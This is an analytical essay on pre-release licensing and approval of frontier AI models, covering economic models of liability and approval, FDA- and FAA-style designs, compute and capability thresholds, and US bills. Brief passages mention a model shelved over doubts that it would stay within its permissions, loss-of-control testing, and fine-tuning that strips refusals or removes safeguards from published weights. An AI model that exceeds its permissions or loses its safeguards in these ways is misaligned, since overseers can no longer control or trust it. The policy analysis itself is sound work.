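Many useful products also benefit people who never pay for them, as a vaccine does by stopping an infection from spreading. For such products, no single level of liability leads the firm to abandon research, release and withdraw at the right times. Suppose the firm earns only 4. Liability of 14 would still bring its loss from a bad product to 10, but because it gains so little from a good one, it would abandon research too soon, release too late and withdraw too early. Liability of 8 would give payoffs of +4 and −4, in the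 same proportion as society's, so the firm would withdraw at the right time. But research would cost as much as before while the stakes would be only 40% as large, so the firm would do too little of it before either giving up or releasing.

When a regulator can withdraw products, the firm pays nothing for harm but loses its income if the regulator withdraws its product. This gives the firm some reason to test before release, because a product that starts with stronger evidence can stay on the market despite more unfavorable evidence later.

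The best combination depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm:

| Benefit the firm doesn't capture | Best combination |
|---|---|
| None | Full liability alone |
| Small | Approval and withdrawal at the ideal standards, plus some liability to discourage research on poor prospects |
| One particular middle level | Approval and withdrawal at the ideal standards, without liability |
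| Large | Approval and withdrawal at more lenient standards, without liability |

The "ideal" standards are those a planner would choose if it also controlled the research. The last row reflects the earlier concern that when firms already do too little research, both lawsuits and strict standards discourage them further. Henry and colleagues point out that governments sped up approval of Covid-19 vaccines and protected their makers from lawsuits. They also argue that the model fits aircraft, where liability matters more, and medicines, where approval matters more. That fit is loose, because they rank the wider benefits of aircraft and drugs by judgement, and nobody can observe the ideal standard needed to judge whether a real agency is lenient.

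American courts have not settled on one answer either. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that federal approval shielded a medical-device maker from certain lawsuits, but a year later it ruled that approval of a drug's label did not shield the drug's maker.

### Firms that can't pay and harm that can't be undone

Liability deters a firm only up to the value of its assets. If a bad product would do $10 billion of damage and the firm is worth $1 billion, the firm has no financial reason to care about the other $9 billion. Henry and colleagues cite earlier work by Steven Shavell and others showing that prior regulation combined with liability does better than liability alone when firms can escape lawsuits or differ in wealth. In their own model, when liability is unavailable and the firm captures most of the benefit, the best approval and withdrawal standards a regulator can set are stricter than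 the ideal ones, because the firm would otherwise push too many poor prospects through testing.

A regulator should demand much less proof before release if it can later withdraw a bad product, but withdrawal loses its value when the damage is permanent. In this example, the earlier payoffs of +1 for a good product and −9 for a bad one apply to each year of a product's ten-year life. If one year of use shows whether the product is good and the regulator can then stop a bad one, release is worthwhile once the regulator's belief that the product is good reaches 0.47. If nobody can stop it, the belief has to reach 0.9.

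Sudden accidents fall between these cases. Henry and colleagues consider a product that causes no visible harm until a single disaster reveals that it is bad. By then the firm already owes the damages and has no reason to withdraw the product, so the regulator has to order the withdrawal. The choice between approval and liability still follows the pattern in the table. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities, such as company mergers, that reveal their effects only once under way and are costly to undo. It identifies conditions under which a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision.

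### Slowing the spread of AI while learning about it

Economists have applied similar reasoning to AI, though mostly to how fast it should spread through the economy. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability, μ, that the technology is dangerous. If λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if the technology is dangerous, then μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ).

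The best policy is to adopt slowly at first, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage, and to speed up as confidence grows. When potential damage is large, a faster-improving technology should eventually spread more slowly, because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it. Also, if its benefits keep growing quickly, a delay of a few years sacrifices little compared with the benefits that come later. When the damage is smaller than the technology's benefits, this result reverses.

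In their numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, a disaster would take an average of 20 years to occur, and half of the sectors would be unable to stop using the technology afterwards. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if AI adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. In the slower-growth case, under their formula no sector adopts the technology for about the first 18 years, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

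These numbers shouldn't be read as a timetable. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, and they warn that the parameters are very uncertain. A more basic problem is that their model assumes society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning from use. There are two periods. Use brings a benefit b, and a dangerous technology also does damage d, which is larger than b. The more widely people use the technology in the first period, the more likely they are to discover the danger. If they can abandon it afterwards, full adoption is worthwhile when the probability of danger is below

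(1 + δ)b / (d + δb),

where δ is the weight on the second period. (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoffs give a plus.)

With b = 1, d = 10 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 17%, compared with 10% without the chance to learn. Gans therefore finds that uncertainty about harm can be a reason to adopt faster, the opposite of Acemoglu and Lensman's result. If adoption is irreversible, the same payoffs justify full adoption only when the probability of danger is below about 5.5%. At a 10% probability, the best course is to start at half of full adoption and expand if nothing goes wrong.

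Neither paper makes a direct case for a veto over models. Acemoglu and Lensman favour taxes that differ by sector or, where those aren't practical, a temporary ban on the technology in the most dangerous sectors. Such a ban restricts uses, so the same model could be allowed in a design studio but barred from a power grid.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) comes closer to approval regulation. It finds that a tax equal to the expected harm falls short because developers and the regulator disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what developers expect. Under the paper's preferred policy, the regulator first decides whether an algorithm can go straight to the public or must go through a limited trial. After a trial, it decides whether to allow release. This policy achieves the best outcome in the model, but what the trial reveals limits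 how good the release decision can be.

### The assumptions that decide the matter for AI

The case for a gate is strongest when tests can find the harm before release, when nobody can undo a release, and when the firm couldn't pay for the damage. Control after release does better when problems show up only in wide use and the regulator can act on them quickly. Frontier AI doesn't fully fit either case, and how a developer releases a model matters as much as what the model can do.

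These models of approval imply that an open-weight release should need much stronger evidence than a hosted release of the same system, because nobody can recall published weights. A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but that can't undo harm that has already happened.

Henry and Ottaviani's argument that expensive research drives firms away is weaker for AI than for medicine, because evaluations usually cost little compared with the profit at stake. Delay could matter more. If a competitor will overtake a model after a year, a three-month review uses up a quarter of the model's time in the lead. A patented drug delayed by three months can still sell for a decade.

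The hardest case is harm that appears only in use and can't be undone, because tests before release miss it and withdrawal comes too late. In Gans's model, it is then better to start small, for example by offering an AI model to a limited group on the developer's own servers and publishing the weights only if no serious problem appears. A developer facing competition might not wait that long voluntarily. To enforce the delay, a regulator would need some power over release, even if most of the evidence came from use rather than prior tests.

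## The case for licensing frontier models before release

AI researchers, policy institutes, senators from both parties and some heads of AI companies have supported licensing frontier models before release. They disagree about what exactly to license, but most start from the same argument.

### From private knowledge to a burden of proof

A developer can watch a model's abilities grow during training, test it without its safeguards, and read logs of problems that arose when its staff used it. Outsiders mostly see the finished product. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a detailed plan for approving frontier models, lists the power to narrow this information gap among the advantages of approval regulation.

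Voluntary disclosure narrows the information gap only as far as the developer wishes. In theory, buyers could push every firm with decent results to publish them by treating silence as bad news, but this works only if buyers know which tests the firm has run. If a system card has no result for some danger, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer skipped the test or withheld a bad result.

A firm can also run the wrong tests in good faith. Salvador's example is Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine for strep throat that the S.E. Massengill Company sold in 1937. The company's laboratory had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and the medicine contained diethylene glycol, a poisonous antifreeze.

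Advocates also argue that a large company can treat a fine as a cost of business, but not a refused licence. Suppose that releasing a flawed model would earn $2 billion, that the developer has a 25% chance of later losing in court, and that the fine would be $1 billion. The expected fine is $250 million, so the developer releases the model. Only a fine above $8 billion would deter it. If the regulator refuses a licence, the developer earns none of the $2 billion while the refusal stands.

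A licensing law also needs penalties for companies that ignore it, but violations are much easier to prove. Anyone can see that a company has released a model without a licence, whereas it may take years to show that a model caused a particular injury.

The last step in the argument is that some harm can't be undone. In 1937 the FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover 633 shipments of the elixir. By the time they had retrieved the remaining 234 gallons, more than 100 people were dead. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them at all. Advocates conclude that developers should have to show that a model is safe enough before release, rather than the public having to show afterwards that it is dangerous.

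This conclusion is weaker when a developer can quickly fix the harm, and it assumes that a test can find the danger in time. A basic toxicity test would have detected the antifreeze, but AI has no test that reliable for many of the harms that most worry advocates.

### A design taken from medical devices

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop used interviews with 20 experts to examine how FDA oversight might apply to foundation models, which are trained on broad data and which other companies adapt to many uses. They looked mainly at the FDA's rules for Class III medical devices, the highest-risk class, which includes pacemakers. Devices are in some ways a closer comparison than drugs because many contain software and manufacturers keep revising them. Stein and Dunlop concluded that foundation models may pose risks at least as great as those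 of Class III devices.

Their plan places checks at several points between the data centre and the final user. A developer would notify the regulator before a large training run and share information about it. The developer would also need approval before putting the model on the market. Companies that build products on the model would answer to the regulators of their own sectors, so a health agency would review a diagnostic tool even if the underlying model already had approval.

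The developer's file would include documentation of the model and its training data, an evaluation of its capabilities and a risk assessment. Independent auditors would also have to examine the model, and the regulator might ask for a supervised trial under realistic conditions. The regulator would assess the critical safety evidence itself rather than rely only on an auditor's verdict. Mandatory fees on the industry would help pay for this. The regulator would also have its own budget for hiring outside testers, so they would depend less on the companies they test.

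After approval, developers and the companies using their models would report incidents, including near misses. An ombudsman could take complaints from the public. If serious problems appeared, the regulator could make developers and hosting platforms restrict, suspend or retire a model.

Checking both the model and its applications gives each regulator a narrower question to answer, though a hospital product might have to wait for two decisions. Updates are a harder problem. A maker of Class III medical devices needs the FDA's agreement for changes that affect safety or effectiveness. A developer may alter a hosted model every few weeks, and small changes in training can affect its behaviour in unintended ways. Requiring approval for every change would create a permanent backlog, but if few changes needed approval, the model in use could soon differ from the one the regulator had examined.

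### A design taken from aircraft

Salvador bases his plan on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new type of aircraft. It covers any model that a developer plans to train with more than a set, very large amount of computation. The process has four stages:

1. The developer applies for permission to train. It describes the model, gives a timetable and estimates how the model's capabilities will progress. The regulator verifies that the agreed safety and security measures are in place.
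2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides draw up a "certification basis". The regulator lists specific requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer carries out the experiments, and the regulator verifies them and checks the results against the list.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card, which states how the developer may release the model and what precautions it must keep up afterwards.

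One hypothetical requirement is that the model gives a novice no significant help in making a nerve agent. The developer could test this with an uplift trial, in which novices attempt related but harmless laboratory tasks, some with the model's help and some without it. If the model passed only because its safeguards blocked dangerous requests, the card could allow access through the developer's servers but forbid publication of the weights, since anyone with the weights could remove the safeguards.

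Because the regulator writes the list of requirements during training, it can add one when a new ability appears. The developer still knows the full list before the final tests. This gives the developer some protection against the problem in Henry and Ottaviani's model, where a regulator that can't commit to a standard keeps asking for one more study.

Few companies would have to apply. Salvador put the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million in 2024 and expected it to reach $1 billion by 2027. A hypothetical certification cost of $50 million would add 50% to the cost of a $100 million model but only 5% to that of a $1 billion one.

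Salvador names five major challenges for his plan, including writing a complete list of requirements, designing experiments that reliably show that a model meets each one, and stopping developers from using a model without permission, for instance inside the company. A computation threshold may also cover safe models. He wants researchers and agencies to start developing better evaluations, release standards and ways to track computing power well before approval begins, so his design is better read as a plan for a future regime than as one a government could adopt now.

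Salvador also cites the safety record of American commercial aviation, which had two deaths between 2010 and 2024 with more than ten million flights a year. Pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation contributed a lot to that record, as did certification. The record also excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people on Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines. The FAA had certified that aircraft after delegating much of the work to Boeing. Salvador's plan also has the developer run the decisive experiments, so the regulator would need enough staff and expertise to catch a flawed one.

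### Hinton's proposal and other recent support

At the May 2023 Senate hearing, Gary Marcus called for a safety review that would weigh risks against benefits before any AI system was released to a very large number of people. He also wanted an agency that could recall systems after release. At the same hearing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an agency that would license the most capable systems. Altman later changed his position, telling senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

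Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for neural network research that helped make modern AI possible, has moved closer to supporting licensing. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and in October 2026 he called for an FDA-style approval system (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). In a podcast interview, he said that a company can't just develop a drug and sell it. It must first convince the FDA, at a cost of about $1 billion, and he thought AI should face at least that kind of requirement (凤凰网, 2026, *AI教父辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*). OpenAI had recently shelved its newest model after tests raised doubts about whether it would follow instructions and stay within its permissions. Under Hinton's proposal, the company would no longer make that decision alone.

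Drug cost estimates as large as $1 billion usually cover all research and development, including the many compounds that fail, so the figure shouldn't be taken as a budget for AI testing. But if the required tests did cost close to that much, the deterrence inequality implies that far fewer developers would gamble on a model they believed to be unsafe.

The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (2026), in *Hinton最新访谈*, reports that Hinton thinks of regulation as a steering wheel more than a brake, and considers a complete halt to AI unrealistic because the technology is too useful and too profitable. He had just attended a closed briefing for senators, where the comparison with drugs came up, and he left slightly more hopeful, though he noted that the senators who came were the ones already worried. His urgency comes from what he called a guess that things could get much worse within a year or two as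 AI speeds up its own development.

A week after the interview, Hinton and fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator, according to Nichols (2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, prefers the comparison with aircraft. He argued in the *Guardian* in September 2026 that a new aircraft enters service only after it has passed every test and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати*, from the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), summarizes his argument. He was replying to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had proposed slowing the most advanced AI development to give safety work time to catch up. Russell objected that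 a slower schedule still doesn't require anyone to prove that a model is safe. He compared it to Boeing launching a new aircraft every year and hoping to have finished testing by then.

The two men's positions are closer than that exchange suggests. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that the release of a model that fails high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under the accompanying proposal, qualified third parties would test models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the government should be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant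 risk of catastrophe. That wording does not necessarily require a veto, because a large fine can also deter a release.

Amodei has since set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI may be used to improve AI. Support from a developer shows that at least one company thinks it could operate under such rules. It is weaker evidence that the rules would serve the public, since a large company can afford compliance more easily than a small rival.

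### What legislators have proposed

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for an AI law in September 2023. Under it, an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting incidents. Most of these conditions concern how the company works, so the scheme resembles bank licensing at least as much as drug approval.

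In April 2024, senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed licences for individual frontier models. The level of access would vary, so a low-risk model might qualify for open-weight release, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers. Their framework covered only biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. Romney and several colleagues introduced a similar bill in December 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

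Hawley and Blumenthal were more cautious about licensing in their next attempt, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and would have the Department of Energy set up a testing programme within 90 days. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. No one could release a covered system, including an open-weight one, without complying. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

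The bill sets no pass mark. The department would test a system for dangers such as loss of control or use by a foreign adversary and then give the developer a report. A developer could still release a system that performed very badly, as long as the developer had taken part and supplied what the department asked for. This is compulsory testing without approval under Carpenter and Ezell's definition. The bill would not itself require licensing, but the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress within 360 days, including certification procedures and licensing requirements.

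Even so, access to the weights would let the department run its own tests, which would make it harder for a developer to show only its best results. The penalty is less impressive. The minimum is $365 million a year, under 4% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, so the bill is open to the same objection that advocates of licensing raise against fines. The bill also defines a "loss-of-control scenario" too loosely, including any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. That could cover a chatbot that writes more paragraphs than it was told to.

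The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, 29 September 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* still listed that as the latest action in June 2026. A broader draft from the Office of Senator Blackburn, a Republican, has a title with the same section headings as the bill, which suggests that she has taken up the same programme. Hawley and Blumenthal will have to reintroduce their bill if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

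Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will then control both chambers and that their leaders have backed calls for AI legislation. President Trump issued an executive order on vetting models in June 2026 but has dismissed calls for regulation, so he could veto a licensing bill if Congress passed one.

A milder option is to require a government test with a deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a framework that requires developers to have models evaluated before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. The center couldn't block a model, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. Models would therefore go unchecked if the center were too understaffed to finish on time. Under a veto without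 a deadline, understaffing would delay releases instead, which gives developers a reason to want the agency properly funded.

### Where the advocates disagree

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, supports scrutiny before release but doubts that a regulator could approve models the way the FDA approves drugs. In a January 2024 summary, the institute argued that the FDA's approach fits best at the level of the application, where a regulator can check whether a product is safe and effective for a known purpose (AI Now Institute, 2024). For a foundation model, somebody would first have to identify every harm it might cause, which may be impossible. The institute suggested that financial regulation, which addresses risks that spread through a whole system, might be a better guide for these models. Its longer report, *Lessons from the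 FDA for AI* (2024), describes a widespread sense in 2023 that the industry needed some friction, but treats deciding what form it should take as the difficult part.

Reviewing individual applications of a model works well for a tool that reads X-rays. The regulator can compare the tool's readings with those of radiologists and measure its errors for different groups of patients. But this kind of review doesn't address a criminal who uses an ordinary chatbot account to break into a company's network, because nobody would apply for approval of that use. Approval of the model itself could address such misuse, but it couldn't establish that the X-ray tool works. Stein and Dunlop propose requiring both kinds of approval, which would take a larger bureaucracy.

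The choice also depends on which harms matter most. Stein and Dunlop give great weight to discrimination and misinformation, which people already experience and researchers can measure. Romney's group left such harms out. Salvador discusses racial stereotypes, faked images and online fraud, but his case for approval rests mostly on the much larger harms that future models might cause.

Advocates who worry about catastrophe also tend to want a different standard of proof. Marcus would weigh risks against benefits, as the FDA does. Russell wants the chance of losing control of a superintelligent system to be at most about 1 in 100 million per year, and says that some company heads put the danger at one in ten or one in five. Spread evenly over 50 years, a one-in-ten risk is about 1 in 500 per year, or 200,000 times his limit. A regulator that balanced risks against benefits might approve a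 very useful model that fell far short of Russell's standard. Two governments could therefore both adopt "FDA-style" licensing and make opposite decisions about the same model.

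## The case that frontier AI does not yet meet the conditions

To license a model, a regulator must be able to tell it from other models, know who is building it and see how it did in tests. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether this is possible for frontier AI. They argue that approval works only under certain conditions, which medicine took most of a century to build up, and that frontier AI may not meet them yet. They argue neither for nor against a veto, and they decline to judge whether approval is the best policy even for drugs.

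### What approval relies on in medicine

Carpenter and Ezell draw six conditions from drug regulation:

- **An identifiable product.** The FDA regulates a molecule, and the law gives that molecule a status of its own, "investigational new drug", before the first human trial.
- **Identifiable firms.** Drug development is expensive, and a company that wants a patent has to come forward and claim the molecule. The sponsor answers for the drug even if another laboratory discovered it.
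- **Tests that measure risk.** Doctors know that many drugs strain the liver, how to detect the damage and what it does to a patient. A trial mostly has to find out how often it happens.
- **Visible testing.** Hospitals, funders and outside statisticians take part in trials, so the regulator knows when one is under way.
- **Visible development.** A company can't easily sell an unapproved drug in secret, partly because insurers pay only for listed products from recognized providers. Some trade goes on at the margins, in nutritional supplements for instance.
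- **A supporting industry and professions.** The number of drug companies is manageable, especially within one disease, and doctors control who gets the product.

Regulation helped create several of these conditions. Trials are visible partly because sponsors have to register the drug, and a "new drug" is a clear category partly because a statute defines it. So if AI lacks a condition today, a law might still create it. But some conditions also depend on the technology, and molecules are unusually easy to regulate.

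### When a change makes a new product

A hosted AI model can change every week, whereas every tablet in a batch of a drug contains the same molecule. The model's developer may train it further (fine-tuning), rewrite its standing instructions, connect it to new tools, or send some requests to a different model under the same name. Other companies build it into software, called scaffolding, that lets it work through long tasks in steps. Any of these changes can affect what the product can do.

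Suppose a developer trains a base model with 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations. In the required hacking test it breaks into 20 of 100 simulated networks. The regulator's limit is 50, so it approves the model for hosted release. Three changes follow in this invented case:

1. The developer trains the model further on programming tasks, with another 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The tuned version breaks into 40 networks.
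2. A software company turns the tuned version into an agent, with a web browser, a command line and up to fifty copies working at once. Nobody has changed any of the model's weights, but the agent breaks into 65 networks.
3. A customer fine-tunes the model inside the agent on its own records, with 10²⁰ operations, for a few hundred dollars. The score stays at 65, but the model now obeys some dangerous requests that it used to refuse.

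If approval of the base model covers everything built on it, people are soon using a product well over the limit. If each change needs fresh approval, a developer that updates its model weekly files 52 applications a year, and its customers may file thousands more. Carpenter writes in his early draft that too narrow a definition lets dangerous models escape review, while too broad a one spreads the regulator's attention over so many products that it misses dangers in the ones it does review. He expected cheap methods of adaptation and models that can build other models to make the problem worse.

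Frequent updates also weaken the evidence from testing. If a model gives no dangerous answer in 3,000 independent tests, the regulator can be 95% confident that the true rate on tests of that kind is below about 0.1%. If those tests are spread over 52 weekly versions, each version gets about 58, and the regulator can be 95% confident only that a given version's rate is below about 5%. It can pool the results only if it has reason to think that the versions behave alike.

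Drug regulators often do have such a reason. The maker of a generic drug doesn't have to repeat the original trials if it shows that its tablet delivers the same molecule to the body in much the same way. AI evaluators have no agreed measurement like that for comparing two versions of a model.

Reports of harm after release raise the same question. If the customer's agent breaks into a real company's network, the fault may lie in the base model, in which case everyone who uses that model needs a warning. It may instead lie in the training for programming, the software company's tools or the customer's records. Drug regulators can combine reports from thousands of patients because those patients all took the same drug.

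Carpenter suggests developing standard evaluations for a standard set of models and then adapting them to new variants. In the example, repeating the hacking test on the agent would have caught the problem. But the law would have to require someone to repeat it, and the software company, which built the agent, never trained a model.

### Compute, capability or company

Legislators have mostly avoided defining a dangerous product directly. They use a trigger, some measurable fact that brings a model or a company under the law. The three main candidates treat the example quite differently:

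| | Trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Breaks into over 50 networks | Made by a company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tuned version | Only if earlier training counts | No | Yes |
| Agent | No new training to count | Yes, if somebody tests it | No |
| Customer's version | Only if earlier training counts | Yes, if somebody tests it | No |

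#### Compute thresholds

The great advantage of training compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that a compute threshold places little burden on the industry because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so once or twice a year. Caputo (2025) notes that when developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pre-training, regulators could also use compute to predict roughly how capable the next model would be.

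He also saw growing evidence that this period was ending. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. The model almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed that year. Models of this type also do better when they use more computing power to produce an answer, which a training threshold doesn't count. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists this as one of four known ways to reach frontier capability while staying under the threshold, along with fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an existing model.

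What counts toward a model's training compute is also debatable. A developer may use one model to write training material for another, or restart a failed run from a saved copy, and a law has to say whether to include the compute used in those operations. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, the largest training run is 16 times bigger after two years, and a threshold set to cover only the leading models then covers many that are well behind them.

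The Institute for Law & AI defends thresholds by arguing that every field of law draws sharp lines across gradual differences, and that legislators can update them. This is a fair argument for using compute to decide who gets a closer look, and *Beyond Training* accepts it for that purpose. But it doesn't address the agent in the example, which used no training compute.

#### Capability thresholds

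A capability threshold targets the capabilities people worry about, but no one knows whether it applies to a model until someone tests it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this rewards developers for not testing. A law requiring the same tests for every version would remove much of that incentive. It would still depend on agreement about which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them, which Ball and Ramakrishnan think is a long way off.

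*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a model or system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This relative definition stays current as the technology advances, and it can include agents. But a model that could help someone make a weapon would stop counting as frontier AI after a year or so, even though it would be just as dangerous.

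A law can also combine triggers. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* notes that officials may designate models below that threshold based on their capabilities.

#### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer instead of the model. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers to banks. A lapse inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later. They think a widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, since its safety depends on constant monitoring and on defences against new attacks.

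Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A developer might let a rival government steal a powerful training method. Or it might own one model that is a very capable agent but lacks biological knowledge and a weaker model that has that knowledge, and the risk would come from using them together.

Their plan also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. A developer would regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its systems. Between reports, it would have to disclose any major decision likely to increase capability substantially, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new product.

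"Substantial" is no easier to define than "new". But a mistake matters less here, because a developer that misapplies the term files a report late, whereas under a veto it would release an unapproved product. Company regulation could still include a veto, and Ball and Ramakrishnan mention nuclear plants, which need operating licences, as the strict end of what their scheme could include. A regulator with a veto would still have to specify which decisions need its permission, so the problem of the changing product would return.

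They address two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. They reply that courts already see through such arrangements in banking and labour law, and that with so few frontier developers the trick would be obvious. The second is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier, and they have no good answer to it. The software company and the customer in the example already fall outside their rule. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a response to a later post by Ball, argues that the debate wrongly treats AI as a single object, when it is a system of layers and the same rule has very different effects on each.

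#### A bill that combines compute and company size

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, sets a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and then classifies developers by size. A "very large" developer has had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It must hire a licensed outside organization to assess its handling of catastrophic risk at least every six months.

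The bill still faces the problem of the changing product. Developers must publish a report before or when they release a model that is new or has a "substantial modification". The bill doesn't define "new". It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a risk assessment necessary. That definition is close to circular, and the bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write the criteria.

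It also adds the compute used in later fine-tuning to that of the original training. Read literally, this could make the customer in the example a frontier developer after a few hundred dollars' worth of work, and require it to publish a report if it offered its version to others. The department may raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to act again to cover a small, efficient and dangerous model.

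### How much a regulator can see

The leading developers are easy to find. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten in the United States. Large training runs need large data centres, and a cloud company that rents out the machines can notice such a run even if the developer doesn't report it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the reporting rules in the 2023 executive order showed that a government can administer such rules. But the American, European and British arrangements all rely on figures that companies report themselves, and nobody knows how accurate a company's figures would be if it wanted to cheat. Koonin (2026) considers verification harder for AI than for earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses, which matters most for developers abroad.

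After finding a company, a regulator still has to observe what it does. Drug companies and banks have departments that deal with regulators, largely because regulation requires them. Carpenter and Ezell describe these departments as translators that make a firm observable. American bank regulators receive hundreds if not thousands of figures on each institution every quarter, including its spending on outside lawyers. When Carpenter and Ezell wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic had staff who documented their catastrophic-risk assessments, but developers' disclosures were inconsistent, and some of their internal testing may never have been written up.

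Visibility is worse further down the chain. The companies that build products on a model often decide which safeguards to use, but they have less money and expertise than the model's developer and can't see much of how the model works. When the weights are public, the regulator may not even know who these companies are. AI does not yet have a profession like medicine's licensed doctors, who occupy this point in the chain and can lose their right to practise.

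Carpenter and Ezell sketch the situations that could result. A regulator might see everything, or it might see a laboratory but not all its tests. It might see all the tests, but the tests might miss something. It might know the original model but never see the modified one, or it might not know that the laboratory exists. In the example above, the regulator is fully informed about the base model but never sees the customer's version.

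Even the FDA has trouble getting firms to complete the follow-up studies they promised. Five years after the 2008 approvals, firms had completed 26 of 85 studies and submitted only 8 more for review. For drugs approved between 2013 and 2016, more than seven in ten such obligations were behind schedule, according to a later count cited in Carpenter's draft. Much of what people propose for AI, such as monitoring, incident reports and tests of each update, would also happen after release, when a regulator has less leverage. A regulator could improve on the FDA's record by making approvals expire, so that the developer of a hosted model would have to submit the evidence to renew its approval.

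### What has changed since 2024

Carpenter and Ezell could still cite a federal duty to report test results, but that duty ended in January 2025, when the executive order behind it was revoked. State law has since replaced part of it. By 2026, three states had passed laws on frontier safety frameworks, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the American advocacy group ARI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists features shared by the laws of California, New York and Illinois, including published safety frameworks, reports on new models, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. To comply, developers need staff to keep records and answer officials, so the compliance departments they lacked are starting to appear.

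These laws make developers more visible but don't set a standard for how safe they must be. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk, and that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their own commitments in the past two years. Lawfare describes a stronger option under consideration in the executive branch, an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer.

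Meanwhile, the product has become harder to define, because more of a system's ability now comes from training after the first large run, from computing power at the time of use, and from agents that combine several models. The condition that firms be identifiable therefore looks closer to being met than it did in 2024, but the condition that the product be identifiable looks further away.

ARI's blueprint says the Trump administration already regularly blocks releases of frontier models on criteria it hasn't specified. Developers therefore face a veto without knowing what they have to show to avoid it.

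### Learning how to regulate

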